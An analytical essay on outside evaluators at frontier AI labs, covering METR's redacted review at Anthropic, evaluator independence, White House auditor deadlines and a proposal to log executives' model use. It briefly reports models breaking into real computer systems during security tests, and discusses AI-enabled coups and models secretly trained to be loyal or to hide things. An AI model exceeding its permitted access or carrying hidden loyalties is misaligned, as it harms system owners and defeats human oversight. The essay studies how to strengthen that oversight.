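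The next assessment went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Their combined effort equalled roughly half a year of one person's full-time work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included figures on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

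In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had meant to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

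Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals could use details of how it speeds up model training. But a company would give the same reason if the details were merely embarrassing, and only METR can tell which is true. The October review had no redactions, even though Anthropic had more power over it. Its reviewers had seen far less, so there was less to remove, and the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic became more secretive within three weeks. As evaluators gain access to more of a company's secrets, the public will probably see a smaller share of what those evaluators know.

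We can compare one public statement with its private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which someone inside Anthropic evidently knew.

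METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

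### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

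The last point is the most important, because an AI developer can send its evaluators home, as a bank can't do with its government supervisor, and METR's staff know it. Their need for good relations seems to have shaped an earlier project too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under terms that included a "silent exit option". If this let a company withdraw without METR announcing it, as the name suggests, readers could not know whether a fifth company had joined and left.

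METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not compromised its independence. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate several times and disputed the company's account of its own threshold. But it has agreed each time with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Both a good evaluator and a timid one would agree if the risk really was low, so it will be hard to tell which METR is until it concludes that a risk is too high and Anthropic wants to go ahead.

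Evaluators can be useful even if they never reach that point, because staff look harder at records when they know an outsider will read them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some, and found a fourth incident among them. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

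The company's own staff, rather than METR, found that fourth incident. The episode fits the old observation that employees do better work when they expect an audit. It is also more convincing than a general improvement in performance would be, because the staff found a specific failure of their own and the company published it. But they were searching transcripts of what models had done, and nobody yet knows whether people would search records of their own decisions as thoroughly.

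### Promises and deadlines

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman made a similar public commitment for OpenAI on 12 September. That month the large AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary pledges include working with outside auditors or evaluators.

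On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for those pledges, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow a month later.

| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
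|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | Begun. METR has published its first results, with heavy redactions |
| OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators | Unclear. In October, three dismissed researchers were still urging the company to follow through |
| Six companies: internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Not yet due |
| Six companies: minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |

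Of the AI labs, Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR evaluators with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic can still require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

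Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic is also using as an evaluator, is a harder case because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. That is close to the conflict Gomez and colleagues warn about, in which an auditor also sells the client something else.

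OpenAI's co-operation is more doubtful. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers it dismissed in October, feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access. They may be wrong, and OpenAI could remove the doubt by naming the evaluators, the date they started and the terms on which they can publish, as Anthropic has largely done.

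The White House timetable requires companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditor should measure those controls against. Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified auditor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A company in a hurry will probably choose a large consulting firm or an evaluator it already knows.

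### Should leaders' own use of models go into the log?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the leaders of AI projects could be among the most dangerous insiders. Anyone who wants to seize power in a country has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, their refusal no longer prevents a coup.

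The head of a frontier developer might have the further advantage of controlling a model much stronger than anyone else's. She could use it to plan strategy, break into computers or sway public opinion before outsiders knew it existed. She could also have models secretly trained to be loyal to her before an army or government bought them.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems among several parties. A rule that binds the chief executive is hard to enforce without a record of what she asks the models to do. Their argument therefore implies a need for a log that covers leaders, that leaders can't switch off, and that someone who doesn't report to them can read.

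There are good objections. Nobody has tried such a coup, and an executive's normal work includes lobbying, studying rivals and planning to grow, so her prompts would often look ambitious. Because real attempts would be so rare, nearly every alert would be false. The log would also hold legal advice, merger plans and decisions about dismissals, which would give power to whoever read it. Davidson and colleagues also worry that heads of state might misuse AI in the same way, and a log read by a government could help them.

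A determined leader could also get round the log by giving the job to a subordinate or having loyal engineers run an unlogged copy of the model. This is the most serious objection, but the log is still useful because a leader who needs loyal engineers needs accomplices again, and any of them can refuse or report her. That would restore some of the protection that could be lost to AI.

A company could deal with most of the other problems by searching leaders' logs only for a short list of actions, such as removing a model's safety filters, training it to hide something, or changing who can read the logs. It could also require both a director and an outside evaluator to approve opening an entry, so that neither could browse alone.

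The case for recording leaders holds even without the risk of a coup. Banks' rules on keeping messages failed partly because supervisors ignored them, and Meta's staff resented a tracking programme that executives could opt out of. Staff have little reason to accept a log that exempts the people with the most power, and adding a few dozen executives would cost almost nothing.

### Who will support, narrow or delay scrutiny?

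Researchers, managers and executives have different things to lose, so they will probably resist in different ways. The predictions below are for frontier developers in 2027, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Group | Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Most support outside evaluators, but far fewer want them to read researchers' own prompts | An anonymous survey finds a majority against evaluators, or equal support for both kinds of access | 75% |
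| Managers | They rarely refuse an audit but often narrow or delay it before a launch | Auditors get answers as quickly in the month before a launch as in other busy months | 70% |
| Executives | They let evaluators in but keep the right to redact what evaluators publish | At least two of the six companies let an evaluator make the final decision on redactions | 80% |
| Executives | They keep their own use of models out of evaluators' reach | At least two of the six companies let an outside body read those logs without executives' consent | 85% |

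Researchers stand to gain from evaluators who can take a warning past their managers. OpenAI engineers spent years asking for tighter security, which suggests that many staff will welcome some scrutiny. But after the dismissals at OpenAI, a researcher might support METR's access in a survey and still turn down an interview with METR. Evaluators could show how common this is by publishing how many people they asked to interview and how many declined.

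A manager loses time to an audit and gets little in return. Refusing would look bad, so she is more likely to ask for a later date, as Sullivan did at WorldCom, or to suggest that the auditor look at a different project. Sometimes the request will be justified, because a team finishing a launch is overloaded. But if workload explains the delays, they should also occur in other busy periods, such as the weeks after a major outage, and not only before launches.

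Executives benefit from announcing that they have let evaluators in, especially while governments are deciding what to require. They also have commercial secrets to protect, and they can use the same redaction rights to hide embarrassing information. The prediction about redactions rests mostly on Anthropic, which has opened up more than its competitors but still withheld most of the key evidence. The prediction about executives' own use is more likely to hold because no law or pledge yet requires them to disclose it, and the executives whose use would be logged are the ones who would have to agree to the log.

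Whether the six companies name an auditor by the 31 December deadline will be an early sign of co-operation. Most probably will, because naming one is easy. The terms of the contracts will be more informative, especially who can end them, what the auditor may publish, and whether the auditor can see records of the chief executive's decisions.
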